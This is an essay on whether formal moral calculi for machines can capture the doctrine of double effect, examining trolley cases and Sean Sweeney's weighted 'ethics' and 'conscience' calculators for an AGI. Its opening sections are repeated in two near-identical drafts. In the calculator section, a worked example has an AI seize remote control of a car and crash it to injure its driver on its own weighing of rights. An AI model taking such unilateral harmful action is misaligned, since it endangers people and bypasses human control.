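# Can a formal moral calculus capture the doctrine of double effect in machine decisions?

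## The doctrine of double effect and the cases that test it

The doctrine of double effect is a principle in moral philosophy about actions that have both a good effect and a bad one. According to the doctrine, a harm that nobody may cause as a means to a good end may sometimes be permissible as a side effect of pursuing that end. A harm is a means if the agent's plan needs it to reach the good outcome, and a side effect if the agent foresees it but the plan doesn't need it. Philosophers usually trace the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that a man under attack may strike a fatal blow if he intends to save his life rather than to kill and uses no more force than he needs. Catholic writers later developed the idea into a list of conditions, and people have since applied it to bombing, abortion and the care of the dying. Chief Justice William Rehnquist relied on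 it in a 1997 US Supreme Court ruling about assisted dying.

Since the mid-2010s, several groups of computer scientists have tried to formalize the doctrine precisely enough for a program to apply it. This requires fixing every term in advance, but theologians and philosophers worked out the doctrine's terms by arguing over examples, and some of those arguments continue.

### The four conditions

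The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reproduces two traditional wordings, one from the New Catholic Encyclopedia and one that Joseph Mangan published in 1949. They agree on the substance. Someone who foresees that an act will do both good and harm may perform it if

- the act is not wrong in itself;
- the harm is not the means by which the good comes about;
- the agent does not intend the harm;
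- the good is great enough, in proportion to the harm, to justify it.

The usual illustration compares two wartime bombers. A tactical bomber destroys a military target, knowing that the blast will kill civilians who live beside it. A terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. Even if both raids kill the same number of people and both crews are equally certain that they will, the doctrine permits the tactical raid, provided the target matters enough, and condemns the terror raid because it uses the deaths as a means. If the civilians had all left town the night before, the tactical bomber would still have achieved his aim, but the terror bomber would not.

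The philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) made a similar point in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* by comparing the driver of a runaway tram with a judge. The driver steers away from five men towards one. If that one man finds a foothold in the tunnel wall and survives, the driver does not "leap off and brain him with a crowbar". The judge plans to have an innocent man executed to calm a mob that will otherwise kill five hostages. If the hanging fails, the judge has to kill him some other way.

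The condition on intention overlaps with the condition on means, since anyone who uses a harm as a means also intends it, but it also rules out harm that the agent wants for its own sake. For Foot, an agent strictly intends exactly what he aims at, either as an end or as a means. Frances Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, describes a driver who turns a trolley away from five people only because the one person on the other track is his enemy and he wants him dead. The death does nothing to save the five, so it is not a means to their rescue, but the driver intends it. Kamm thinks it is still permissible for him to turn the trolley, and she counts the case against the doctrine. A formal model that represents only what causes what will permit the driver's act, unlike one that also represents his aims.

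The requirement that the act not be wrong in itself excludes some acts whatever their effects. Foot's judge would corrupt the course of justice, which on many views is enough to rule out the act. Foot saw that this complicated her example, so she replaced the judge with a private individual who kills an innocent man and passes him off as the culprit, which is still horrifying. The doctrine doesn't list the acts that are wrong in themselves, so whoever applies it has to supply the list.

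People who offer "it was only a side effect" as a complete defence forget the condition of proportionality. Foot recalls merchants who sold, as cooking oil, something they knew to be poisonous. They were murderers even though the deaths were not part of their plan. The same applies to a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. Many versions of the doctrine add that the agent must look for a less harmful way of reaching the same end, and the political theorist Michael Walzer argued that soldiers must accept some extra risk themselves to spare civilians. The doctrine does not specify how much good is enough to justify a harm. Some Catholic writers judge proportion by the certainty of the harm and its closeness to the act, as well as its size. Critics complain that the condition is so vague that other, unstated principles end up deciding cases. A programmer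 who encodes the condition has to choose a threshold.

There is also a choice about how strict to make the doctrine. The traditional Catholic version forbids killing an innocent person as a means, however many lives it would save. Secular versions often allow a harm that serves as a means if it does enough good, but require a stronger justification than for the same harm as a side effect. The two versions agree about most cases where few lives are at stake and disagree when there are many.

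### Switch, Footbridge and Loop

Foot's tram became the most used example in the subject. Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976) named the puzzle and added a case in which someone could push a man into the trolley's path. Her *The Trolley Problem* (1985) replaced the driver with a bystander and added a looping track. Three of the resulting cases matter most for the doctrine.

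**Switch.** A trolley with failed brakes is heading for five workmen who cannot get off the track, and its driver has fainted. A bystander can throw a switch to turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one workman who is also stuck. If she does nothing, the five will die.

**Footbridge.** The trolley is again heading for five workmen. The bystander is on a footbridge over the track, next to a very large man who is leaning over the railing. Only a heavy weight in the trolley's path will stop it, and nothing nearby except the man is heavy enough. If she does nothing, the five die and he lives. If she pushes him onto the track, the trolley kills him, his body stops it, and the five live.

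**Loop** is Switch with extra track. The main track and the side track join in a loop beyond the people standing on them, so a trolley turned onto the side track would come round and hit the five if nothing stopped it. The one workman on the side track is heavy enough to stop it. If the bystander does nothing, the trolley kills the five, and their bodies stop it before it reaches the one. If she throws the switch, the trolley kills the one, his body stops it, and the five live.

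In all three cases, five people die if the bystander does nothing and one dies if she acts. A procedure given only the number of deaths has to treat the cases alike.

On the standard reading, the doctrine permits the bystander in Switch to turn the trolley. Throwing a switch is not wrong in itself, she does not want the workman to die, his death contributes nothing to the rescue, and she saves five people while one dies. The doctrine forbids her to push the man in Footbridge, because the trolley hitting him is what saves the five. Thomson offered a quick test of whether an agent is using someone, which is to suppose that the one person had vanished just before the agent acted. The bystander could still save the five in Switch, but not in Footbridge, where she would have no one to push. She could not save them in Loop either, yet Thomson thought she may turn the trolley, since a bit of extra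 track could hardly make a major moral difference. Philosophers still dispute whether the doctrine has to forbid turning it in Loop.

Even the standard verdict on Switch, that the bystander may turn the trolley, is disputed. Thomson changed her mind about it in 2008. She imagined a bystander who can also turn the trolley onto himself. She argued that he may not impose on a stranger a sacrifice that he could make himself but won't, and that nobody is obliged to sacrifice his life, so he should let the five die. She then argued that removing the option of self-sacrifice does not permit him to kill the stranger. Kamm was not persuaded. Fitzpatrick, another critic, replied that morality cannot demand so extreme a sacrifice, while the reasons for limiting the damage remain as strong as before. Some absolutist defenders of the doctrine deny that it permits turning the trolley. The standard verdicts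 are still the natural benchmark for a formal model, because most of the modelling literature aims to reproduce them. But a model that reproduces the verdict on Switch has only matched a majority opinion among philosophers, which could be wrong.

### Doing, allowing and rights

Other principles lead to the same verdicts in some of these cases, so someone trying to formalise the doctrine can easily formalise one of them by mistake. Foot herself eventually rejected the doctrine in favour of the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. She argued that we have a strict duty not to injure people and a weaker duty to aid them. Her tram driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so he should kill as few people as possible. The judge would injure one man to aid others, which the weaker duty does not justify.

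The distinction between doing and allowing is different from the one between means and side effect, as Foot's own examples show. Suppose someone decides not to feed a starving beggar because medical researchers need a body. He only allows the death, but he intends it as a means. Now suppose a hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. The hospital would kill the sixth patient, but his death would be a side effect, of no use to anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives a simpler pair of examples. In one, a person lets a child drown in order to inherit his fortune. In the other, a driver runs someone over while trying to avoid killing a larger number.

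The gas case is awkward for the doctrine. Five lives stand against one, as in Switch, and all four conditions seem to hold, yet Foot thought that the hospital must not make the gas, and Thomson and Kamm agree with her. A defender of the doctrine could answer that the harm is out of proportion, but the numbers are the same as in Switch, so the difference would have to come from something else. The doing/allowing principle gives the wrong answer in Switch, at least by the standard verdict, because Thomson's bystander would be killing one person where she could merely let five die. Kamm adds a case where the principle allows too much instead of too little. A trolley driver, who will otherwise kill five people, can press a button that topples a man off a bridge and into the trolley's path. If all that matters is killing fewer people, he should press it. I suspect most readers would agree with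 Kamm that he may not, and the doctrine also forbids it.

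## The doctrine of double effect and the cases that test it

The doctrine of double effect is a principle in moral philosophy about actions that have both a good effect and a bad one. It holds that causing harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end is sometimes permissible, even when causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. A harm is a means if the agent's plan needs it to reach the good outcome, and a side effect if the agent foresees it but the plan could do without it. Philosophers usually trace the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that a man under attack may strike a fatal blow if he intends to save his life rather than to kill and uses no more force than he needs. Catholic writers later developed the idea into a list of conditions, and people have since applied it to bombing, abortion and the care of the dying. William Rehnquist, then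 chief justice of the United States, relied on it in a 1997 ruling about assisted dying.

Since the mid-2010s, several groups of computer scientists have tried to state the doctrine precisely enough for a program to apply it. A program needs a fixed meaning for every term, but theologians and philosophers worked out the doctrine's terms by arguing over examples, and some of those arguments continue.

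### The four conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reproduces two traditional wordings, one from the New Catholic Encyclopedia and one that Joseph Mangan published in 1949. They agree on the substance. Someone who foresees that an act will do both good and harm may perform it if

- the act is not wrong in itself;
- the harm is not the means by which the good comes about;
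- the agent does not intend the harm;
- the good is great enough, in proportion to the harm, to justify it.

The usual illustration compares two wartime bombing raids. A tactical bomber destroys a military target, knowing that the blast will kill civilians who live beside it. A terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. In the example, both raids kill the same number of people, and both crews are equally certain of the deaths. The doctrine permits the tactical raid if the target matters enough, but condemns the terror raid because there the deaths are the means. If the civilians had all left town the night before, the tactical bomber would still achieve his aim, but the terror bomber would not.

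The philosopher Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, made a similar point with a runaway tram and a judge. The tram's driver steers away from five men towards one. If that one man finds a foothold in the tunnel wall and survives, the driver does not "leap off and brain him with a crowbar". The judge plans to have an innocent man executed to calm a mob that will otherwise kill five hostages. If the hanging fails, the judge has to kill the man some other way.

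Anyone who uses a harm as a means intends it, but the condition on intention also covers harm that the agent wants for its own sake. Frances Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, describes a driver who turns a trolley away from five people only because the one person on the other track is an enemy he wants dead. The driver intends the death, although it is not a means of saving the five. Kamm thinks he may still turn the trolley, and she counts the case against the doctrine. A formal model that represents only causes and effects will permit the driver's act, while one that also represents his aims will forbid it. It is hard, though, to decide how much of what follows from an act is intended. Someone who dynamites a man out of a cave mouth, for example, might say that he never intended the death.

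The requirement that the act not be wrong in itself excludes some acts regardless of their effects. Foot's judge would corrupt the course of justice, and on many views that alone rules out the act. Foot saw that this complicated her example, so she replaced the judge with a private individual who kills an innocent man and passes him off as the culprit, which is still horrifying. The doctrine does not list the acts that are wrong in themselves, so whoever applies it must supply the list.

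People who offer "it was only a side effect" as a complete defence forget the proportionality condition. Foot recalls merchants who knowingly sold a poisonous substance as cooking oil. The deaths were not part of their plan, but the merchants were still murderers. The same would be true of a doctor who treated the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. Many versions add that the agent must look for a less harmful way of reaching the same end, and Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that agents must accept some extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to limit the harm. The doctrine leaves open how much good is enough. Some Catholic writers judge proportion by the certainty of the harm and its closeness to the act, as well as its size. Critics complain that the condition is so vague that other, unstated principles end up deciding cases. A programmer who implements the condition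 has to choose a specific threshold.

Versions of the doctrine also differ in strictness. The traditional Catholic version forbids killing an innocent person as a means, however many lives it would save. Secular versions can be less strict, requiring a stronger justification for a harm that serves as a means than for the same harm as a side effect, but accepting that enough good could provide it. A strict and a less strict version can both forbid killing one person as a means of saving five, yet disagree about killing one to save five million.

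### Switch, Footbridge and Loop

In *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1976) named Foot's tram puzzle the trolley problem and added a case in which someone could push a man into the trolley's path. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) replaced the driver with a bystander as the person who must choose, and added a case with a looping track.

In *Switch*, a trolley with failed brakes is heading for five workmen who cannot get off the track. The driver has fainted. A bystander can throw a switch to turn the trolley onto a side track, which would save the five but kill one workman who is stuck there. If she does nothing, the five will die.

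In *Footbridge*, the trolley is again heading for five workmen. The bystander is on a footbridge over the track, next to a very large man who is leaning over the railing. Only a heavy weight in the trolley's path will stop it, and the man is the only thing heavy enough within reach. If she does nothing, the five die and he lives. If she pushes him, the trolley kills him, his body stops it, and the five live.

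*Loop* adds track to Switch so that the main track and the side track join beyond the people on them. A trolley on the side track would circle back and hit the five if nothing stopped it, but the one workman there is heavy enough to stop it. If the bystander does nothing, the trolley kills the five, and their bodies stop it before it reaches the one. If she throws the switch, the trolley kills the one, his body stops it, and the five live.

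In every case, five people die if the bystander does nothing and one dies if she acts. A procedure that uses only the number of deaths has to treat the cases alike.

The doctrine's standard verdict on Switch is that the bystander may turn the trolley. Throwing a switch is not wrong in itself, she does not want the workman to die, his death does not help save the five, and she saves five people while one dies. The standard verdict on Footbridge is that she may not push the man, because she would save the five by having the trolley hit him. Thomson considered a quick test of whether an agent is using someone, which asks whether the agent could still save the five if the one person had gone out of existence just before she acted. The bystander could still save them in Switch, but not in Footbridge, where she would have nobody to push. She could not save them in Loop either, yet Thomson thought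 she may turn the trolley there, since a bit of extra track could hardly make a major moral difference. Philosophers still dispute what the doctrine implies about Loop.

Even the usual verdict on Switch, that the bystander may turn the trolley, is disputed. Thomson changed her mind about it in 2008. She imagined a bystander who can also turn the trolley onto himself. She argued that he may not impose on a stranger a sacrifice he could make himself but declines to make, and that nobody is obliged to give up his life, so he should let the five die. She then argued that he still may not kill the stranger if he cannot sacrifice himself instead. Kamm was not persuaded, and Fitzpatrick replied that morality cannot demand so extreme a sacrifice, while the reasons for limiting the damage remain compelling. Some absolutist defenders of the doctrine also deny that it permits anyone to turn the trolley.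 A model that gives the usual verdict on Switch therefore matches a widely held opinion rather than a known moral fact.

### Doing, allowing and rights

Other principles give the same verdicts in some of these cases, so a modeller could easily implement one of them by mistake. Foot eventually rejected the doctrine in favour of the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. She argued that people have a strict duty not to injure others and a weaker duty to aid them. Her tram driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so he should kill as few as possible. The judge would injure one man to aid others, which the weaker duty does not justify.

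Foot's own examples show that this distinction differs from the one between means and side effects. Suppose someone decides not to feed a starving beggar because medical researchers need a body. He only allows the beggar's death, but he intends it as a means of providing the body. Now suppose a hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. The hospital would be killing the sixth patient, but his death would be purely a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives a simpler pair of examples, a person who lets a child drown to inherit the child's fortune and a driver who runs someone over while trying to avoid killing a larger number of people.

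The gas case is awkward for the doctrine. As in Switch, acting would save five people and kill one, and all four conditions seem to hold. But Foot thought that the hospital must not make the gas, and Thomson and Kamm agree with her. A defender of the doctrine could answer that the harm is out of proportion, but since the numbers are the same in Switch, something else would have to explain the difference.

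Foot's alternative also has problems. In Switch, it forbids Thomson's bystander from turning the trolley, because she would be killing one person where she could merely let five die. The standard verdict is that she may turn it. Kamm adds a case in which a trolley driver, who will otherwise kill five people, can press a button that topples a man off a bridge and into the trolley's path. If all that matters is killing fewer people, he should press it. Kamm thinks he may not, and here the doctrine of double effect gives the same verdict.

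Claims about rights are different again. Thomson accepts that a gain in total welfare is not enough to justify infringing someone's right. But she also thinks that the bystander in Switch probably does infringe the workman's right to life, and may do so anyway. A model that simply forbade every infringement would therefore forbid too much. Her best example for keeping rights and means apart involves a mayor. He has put picnic tables on a disused side track and guaranteed the patients of a nearby hospital that no trolley will ever come down it. One of them is having lunch there when a runaway trolley heads for five workmen, and the mayor happens to be standing at the switch. The patient's death would be a side effect, just as the workman's is in Switch, so the condition on means raises no objection. Thomson thinks it plain that the mayor may not turn the trolley, because he gave his word and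 the patient relied on it. (She was surprised to find that some people disagreed.)

Kamm uses the term "side constraint" for a limit that takes priority over producing the greater good rather than merely weighing against it. On one view, such constraints are rights. In its strict form, the doctrine amounts to a proposed side constraint that rules out harm as a means but allows some harm as a side effect.

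### What a formal model would have to do

A moral calculus is a formal procedure that takes a description of a situation and returns a verdict on each option. People have built or specified quite a few. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, found 49 papers describing 48 machines with some ethical theory in them, whether programmed in or learned from data. The modeller is the person who chooses the facts, values, labels and causal links that a calculus takes as input.

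Some calculi are scored models, which give each option a number based on weights for lives, rights and whatever else the modeller includes, then compare the numbers. If each life is worth one point and nothing else counts, throwing the switch and pushing the man both score four points higher than doing nothing. To separate them, the modeller has to add another factor, perhaps a penalty for using a person, and decide how large it is.

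Other calculi are logical and derive the verdict from conditions that an option either meets or fails. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) contains an example that uses no quantities. A job applicant plans to murder her rival to get a job and hold it securely. The system tests whether she could also will that everyone act on such a plan. In that world murder both would and would not be an effective way to secure a job, so the plan contradicts itself and she is not permitted to act on it. The system can derive this contradiction only after the modeller has supplied two facts about how the world works.

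*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) presents a logical calculus for the doctrine. Its program tries to prove, from a list of statements about the situation, that nothing forbids the action, that the agent intends some good effect and no bad one, that the bad effects do not bring about the good ones, and that the net benefit exceeds a set amount. This calculus also uses numbers, but only in the last condition, so a large net benefit cannot make up for failing another condition.

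In the rescue simulations of *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026), a utilitarian agent entered hazardous areas to reach extra victims, breaking the rule against this more often than any other agent. The agents with the rule built in never broke it. In the runs where crossing a hazard also took extra time, one of them rescued more victims than the utilitarian agent. The rule restricted where agents could go and did not distinguish means from side effects, so the results bear on constraints in general but do not test the doctrine.

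To capture the doctrine, a calculus must at least give the same verdicts. A two-line lookup table meets that standard for Switch and Footbridge. A rule that forbids laying hands on people also meets it for those two cases, but fails in Kamm's variant, where a button topples the man without anyone touching him. The verdicts to match are the doctrine's own, so if the doctrine permits making the gas in the gas case, a faithful calculus must permit it too, however many people find that wrong.

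A stricter standard requires the same verdicts for the same reasons. Thomson's 1985 theory shows why the reasons matter. In her view, the bystander may turn a threat to five people into a threat to one, as long as the way she does it doesn't infringe an important right of that person. This permits Switch but forbids Footbridge, because toppling a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt. These verdicts match the doctrine's, but whether the death is a means makes no difference in Thomson's theory. A test that used only Switch and Footbridge would miss this difference. It shows up in the gas case, where Thomson's theory rules out the fumes because they are a new threat.

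One can test the reasons behind a verdict by changing only whether the harm is a means and checking whether the verdict changes. The verdict should also stay the same when only the wording changes. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers reversed language models' ethical verdicts by rephrasing the cases without altering their moral content.

Other cases are ones the modeller did not have in mind. Kamm describes the usual work on trolley cases as a cycle in which someone proposes a principle that fits the known examples and someone else invents an example that breaks it. She does this to one of her own principles, which permits turning the trolley because, roughly, its moving away is the same thing as the five people being safe. She adds a tractor that is also heading for the five, and has the trolley press a switch that stops the tractor as it moves away.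 Turning the trolley still seems permissible, but its moving away is no longer the same thing as the five being safe, so the principle does not cover the case.

New cases are a fair test only if their descriptions don't already contain the answer. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. All but one scored the models' verdicts, fewer than half asked for justifications, and only one supplied raw information from which a model had to pick out the morally relevant details itself. The risk of supplying the answer is greater with formal calculi, because somebody has to write the input by hand. If the description of Footbridge already marks the man's death as a means, the calculus doesn't have to work that out.

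## A calculus that scores rights and lives

Sean Sweeney's scored model is worth a close look mainly because anyone with a pocket calculator can work out what it implies about a runaway trolley. Sweeney, who posts on LessWrong as sweenesm, is a ceramic engineering researcher by training and developed the model alone and unpaid. He published it in instalments on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites with many readers interested in AI risk. The first instalment, an "ethics calculator", was online by January 2024. An equation for the weight of a right to life followed in April, a "conscience calculator" in August, and a revised treatment of rights on 12 December. In March 2024 Sweeney told EA Forum readers that LessWrong users had mostly downvoted his work, and asked them why.

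Sweeney wanted to keep artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly human abilities across many fields, from harming people in pursuit of some goal. He did not set out to formalise the doctrine of double effect, but he still has to explain why saving five lives does not automatically justify taking one. Many philosophers use the doctrine to explain this, while Sweeney tries to do it by adding up weights.

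### Adding up value

The first post, *Towards an Ethics Calculator for Use by an AGI*, ranks options by their expected long-term value, where value means support for life and for experiences that people find positive on balance. For each option, someone lists the good and bad changes it would bring and estimates a few parameters for each change. The program turns these into weights and adds them. The most ethical option is the one with the largest net gain or, if none has a net gain, the smallest net loss.

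By March 2024, in *Update on Developing an Ethics Calculator to Align an AGI to*, the list had 55 kinds of change, from the extinction of a species to setting a bad example. "Someone dying" and "violating right to life" are separate entries, so the model counts both the lost life and the violated right when someone is killed, but only the lost life when someone is allowed to die. Everything distinctive in the model's trolley verdicts comes from the added penalty for violating the right to life.

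A life the agent saves by acting would be lost if she did nothing, so counting it under both options doubles the difference between them. Sweeney at first scored doing nothing as zero and measured everything else against it. He later rewrote the list of harms and benefits so that no entry was merely the opposite of another, which let inaction have its own entries.

Sweeney's system otherwise counts experiences, but it also counts a rights violation as a harm because of how it affects other people's behaviour. People who hear that somebody's rights have been violated feel less safe, spend effort protecting themselves and trust each other less, so they build less that is of value. In principle, a researcher could measure that loss and set the weight accordingly. Sweeney instead chose his weights by feel, and he deliberately gave rights a large weight because he feared that an AGI would otherwise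 violate them on a massive scale for the greater good.

### The weight of a right to life

The equation from April 2024 gives the weight *w* of one person's right to life:

*w* = 1,000,000 × (1 − *h* × *c*) / (1 + 9,999 × *h*)

Here *h* is how far the person is already in harm's way and *c* is how culpable they are for being there, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The units are roughly lives, so a typical life counts as about 1. Someone entirely out of harm's way has a right to life worth a million lives, while someone fully in harm's way through no fault of their own has a right to life worth 100 lives.

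Most of that fall comes from the denominator, which grows from 1 to 10,000 as *h* goes from 0 to 1. Culpability is multiplied by *h*, so it matters little for people who are mostly safe. The weights for a few combinations are as follows.

| Harm's way (*h*) | Blameless (*c* = 0) | Half culpable (*c* = 0.5) | Wholly culpable (*c* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 90,917 | 90,872 | 90,826 |
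| 0.01 | 9,902 | 9,852 | 9,803 |
| 0.1 | 999 | 949 | 899 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 150 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 0 |

A person's *h* is 1 if the hazard will reach them unless somebody intervenes. For everyone else, *h* depends first on whether they are "blocking the safety exit", that is, standing where the danger would otherwise go harmlessly. The workman on the side track in Switch seems to fit that description. For people who are not in the way, *h* depends on how easily someone could put them in danger, which Sweeney illustrates with variations on Footbridge. It is easy to endanger a man who is leaning over the edge and could be unbalanced. It takes limited difficulty to endanger a man standing 20 feet back, whom somebody strong could still force over the edge. It takes significant difficulty to lure someone onto a camouflaged catapult a quarter of a mile away and launch him exactly onto the track.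 For that last class, *h* is 0.001, which gives a weight of about 90,900 when *c* is 0.5.

Thomson's very large man is leaning over the railing, so in this model he has a weaker right to life than if he were standing a few steps back. The doctrine of double effect treats the two positions alike, because his body stops the trolley in both.

Sweeney defends *h* on the grounds that people want some control over when they are at risk. If anyone could be thrown into danger whenever it would save more people, everyone would have to guard against that all the time. He also thinks it more responsible to accept bad luck than to shift it onto someone else. The calculus includes culpability partly to handle cases like the pedestrian who deliberately jumps in front of a self-driving car. If the car always saved the pedestrian by sacrificing its passenger, people could commit murder by jumping into the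 road. Sweeney's March update lists this among the "crazy" results an ethics calculator has to avoid.

### Working the trolley cases

In the conscience version, killing someone carries a penalty equal to the weight, *w*, of that person's right to life, and letting someone die carries a penalty of 1. A bystander may therefore kill one person to save five only if that person's *w* is below 5.

In the most favourable case, the one person is fully in harm's way and his weight is 100 × (1 − *c*), which drops below 5 only if his culpability exceeds 0.95. The April version counts the lost life as well as the right, which raises the limit to 0.96. But the workman in Switch isn't fully in harm's way, because the trolley will miss him if nobody touches the switch. If his *h* is below about 0.952, no degree of culpability brings his weight under 5, so the bystander may not turn the trolley. She may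 not push the man in Footbridge either, since according to the first post, people on a footbridge are in very little danger and people on connected tracks are in a good deal more.

In the model, the two cases therefore differ only in degree. More than 100 people must be on the main track to justify killing a blameless workman, and possibly many more, depending on his *h*. For a man as hard to reach as the catapult victim, the number is about 90,900.

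Sweeney is content with the verdict on Switch. In the first post he describes his view as similar to the one in A. W. Friedman's 2002 doctoral thesis, *Minimizing Harm*, and to Thomson's view after she changed her mind in 2008. But he argues for it differently. Thomson asked what a bystander may impose on a stranger when he would decline to bear it himself. Sweeney argues directly from rights, saying that killing the one violates his right to life and letting the five die violates nobody's. His argument also includes a number at which the answer changes, which Thomson's, as it stands, does not.

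Accepting this verdict lets Sweeney avoid a problem that occupies most writers on the subject. Kamm points out that a constraint on harming people is hard to state if it doesn't rule out turning the trolley and killing one person to save five. Sweeney's constraint, to the extent that he has one, does rule that out. But he therefore disagrees with the majority about the case that serves as the first test for most formal models. He notes that a modeller who wanted the usual verdict could score the bystander as Sweeney scores the driver.

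He also gives a reason based on incentives. If bystanders always saved the larger group, people could take whatever risks they liked as long as enough of them took them together. He compares this to the bank bailouts of 2008. The comparison doesn't fit the workmen well, since nothing in Thomson's story suggests that they chose to stand on the track in a group of five because they expected someone to divert trolleys away from larger groups.

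The driver's case differs because, for Sweeney, he may count as killing whichever group he hits. He would then violate five rights to life by staying on course and one by steering away. With the five fully in harm's way and blameless, staying on course has a weight of 5 × 100 = 500. Steering has the weight of the workman on the side track, which is below 500 once his *h* exceeds about 0.2. So the driver should steer, provided the modeller regards someone on a connected track as at least one-fifth in harm's way. This is close to Foot's reason for letting her tram driver steer, which is that he should kill as few people as possible.

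Kamm argued against that reasoning with her button case, in which the driver can save the five by pressing a button that topples a man off a bridge. She holds that he may not press it. Sweeney's equation can give the same verdict, because the man on the bridge is mostly out of harm's way and his right may outweigh the 500, but only while his *h* stays below 0.2. The verdict also changes if enough people are on the track. At an *h* of 0.001, the equation implies that the driver should press the button once there are about 910.

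The verdict that most plainly conflicts with the doctrine is in a footnote to the April post. Suppose a villain has tied five people to the track and then reconsiders. He can open a trap door under a man on a footbridge, whose body will stop the trolley. Sweeney holds that, from the villain's own position, everyone he can affect is fully in harm's way, because they will suffer whatever he does if nobody intervenes. All six people therefore have equal rights, so the villain's best choice is to drop the man and murder one person instead of five. But the man's body stops the trolley, as in Footbridge. The strict form of the doctrine forbids this, with no exemption for agents who created the danger.

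### From value to conscience

The first version had trouble with large numbers of small harms. Sweeney imagined a switch that would kill one person if flipped and make everyone in the world feel a pinch if not. With enough people, the pinches add up to more than a life. He first tried to fix this by letting people waive their claims. He thought many would not want a death on their conscience just to avoid a pinch, so the calculator should leave their pain out of the sum.

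That does not help with every such case. Sweeney realised that if his conscience had a finite weight, the calculator would recommend torturing one person whenever doing so brought enough happy people into existence. He wrote in a comment that while working on his own form of utilitarianism, he had come to see that people's consciences "are not naturally classic utilitarian in nature". He decided to quantify conscience directly and use the result for decisions, whatever the full theory of value might imply.

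The conscience calculator of August 2024 starts from a list of possible breaches, such as lying, stealing, killing or failing to help. An AGI would work out several ways to reach its goal and choose one that involved no significant breach. If every way involved some breach, it would choose the one with the lowest total weight. Most breaches fall into two levels, with lexical priority between them, so no number of breaches at the lower level can outweigh one at the higher. The higher level includes torture and the intentional killing of a human. The lower level includes theft, lying for the rest of one's life, and minor pain such as the pinches, which can therefore no longer add up to a killing.

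This version also explains why it would be wrong to kill someone in secret, which is hard to explain with the earlier argument from other people's behaviour. Replying to a post about an invisible button that kills a stranger, Sweeney wrote that he would know what he had done even if nobody else did. He would trust himself less and suspect that others might do the same to him.

The way the calculus ranks failures to help has a strange effect on the trolley cases. Failing to save someone right in front of you, when it would require little sacrifice, is a higher-level breach than failing to save someone you don't directly experience, either in person or over live video. Sweeney defends this difference on the grounds that people feel worse about the first failure, and that they trust someone who saves a child drowning nearby more than someone who worries only about strangers far away.

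Suppose an operator in a control room can divert a runaway train from a crowd of 200,000 towards one person whose right weighs 90,900. If she sees the crowd on a screen, both breaches are on the higher level, so the comparison is between 200,000 and 90,900, and she should divert the train. If she has only a written report of the crowd, letting them die is a lower-level breach, and she may not divert the train however many people the report mentions. The model therefore follows the strict Catholic version of the doctrine when the victims are unseen, but a secular version that allows large enough numbers to override the prohibition when they are visible. Neither version distinguishes between victims the operator can see and victims she only reads about.

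Sweeney also wanted to soften the border between the levels, since nobody can say exactly where minor pain becomes major pain. He suggests splitting a doubtful case in proportion to one's confidence. If one is 55% confident that an hour of some pain belongs on the higher level, 55% of its weight goes there and the rest goes on the lower level. But in his own illustrative figures, a milder pain has a 1% chance of belonging on the higher level, so 1% of its weight would outrank any amount of lying and theft, which the hard border was meant to prevent.

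### Blame and self-defence

The December 2024 revision deals with people who endanger others. Sweeney ranks blameworthiness from 0 to 7. Levels 0 to 3 cover bad luck, ignorance and poor planning, and level 4 covers acts such as knowingly ignoring safety rules. Level 5 covers people who are highly distracted, severely impaired or show a reckless disregard for life. Level 6 is bad intent in the moment, and level 7 is premeditated bad intent. From level 4 upwards, each level caps the weight of the person's right to life: about 100,000 at level 4, 3 at level 5, 0.01 at level 6 and 0.001 at level 7. The caps apply only when the person has helped create the situation and is about to violate someone else's rights in it.

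Sweeney's worked example is a bystander AI that can take over a car by remote control. The driver is so distracted that he has not seen the light turn red, and a pedestrian is crossing legally. The AI could swerve the car into a barrier, injuring the driver instead. It should not do this to protect one pedestrian, because the driver's right still weighs about 3, but it should to protect four, because 4 is more than 3. If the AI is unsure how blameworthy someone is, it averages the ceilings for the possible levels. For example, a 50% chance of level 5 and a 50% chance of level 6 gives a ceiling of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 1.505.

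Under the doctrine, the driver's injury in the same case is a side effect, because stopping the car protects the pedestrians and the injury contributes nothing to that. The remaining issue is proportion, and most people applying the doctrine would probably swerve to save two or three pedestrians. The model permits swerving only to save at least four, even though the driver is at fault. His fault strongly affects the model's result but is not part of the doctrine's four conditions.

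The ceiling on the weight of a person's right to life falls sharply between levels 4 and 5. The level 4 ceiling is too high to matter in practice, because anyone whom others could put in danger already has an *h* of at least 0.001 and therefore a weight below 91,000. Sweeney puts "improper or poorly maintained equipment" at level 4 and moves it to level 5 if it is "egregiously" so. Someone who judges a driver's neglect of his brakes to be egregious therefore cuts the weight of his right to life by a factor of about 30,000.

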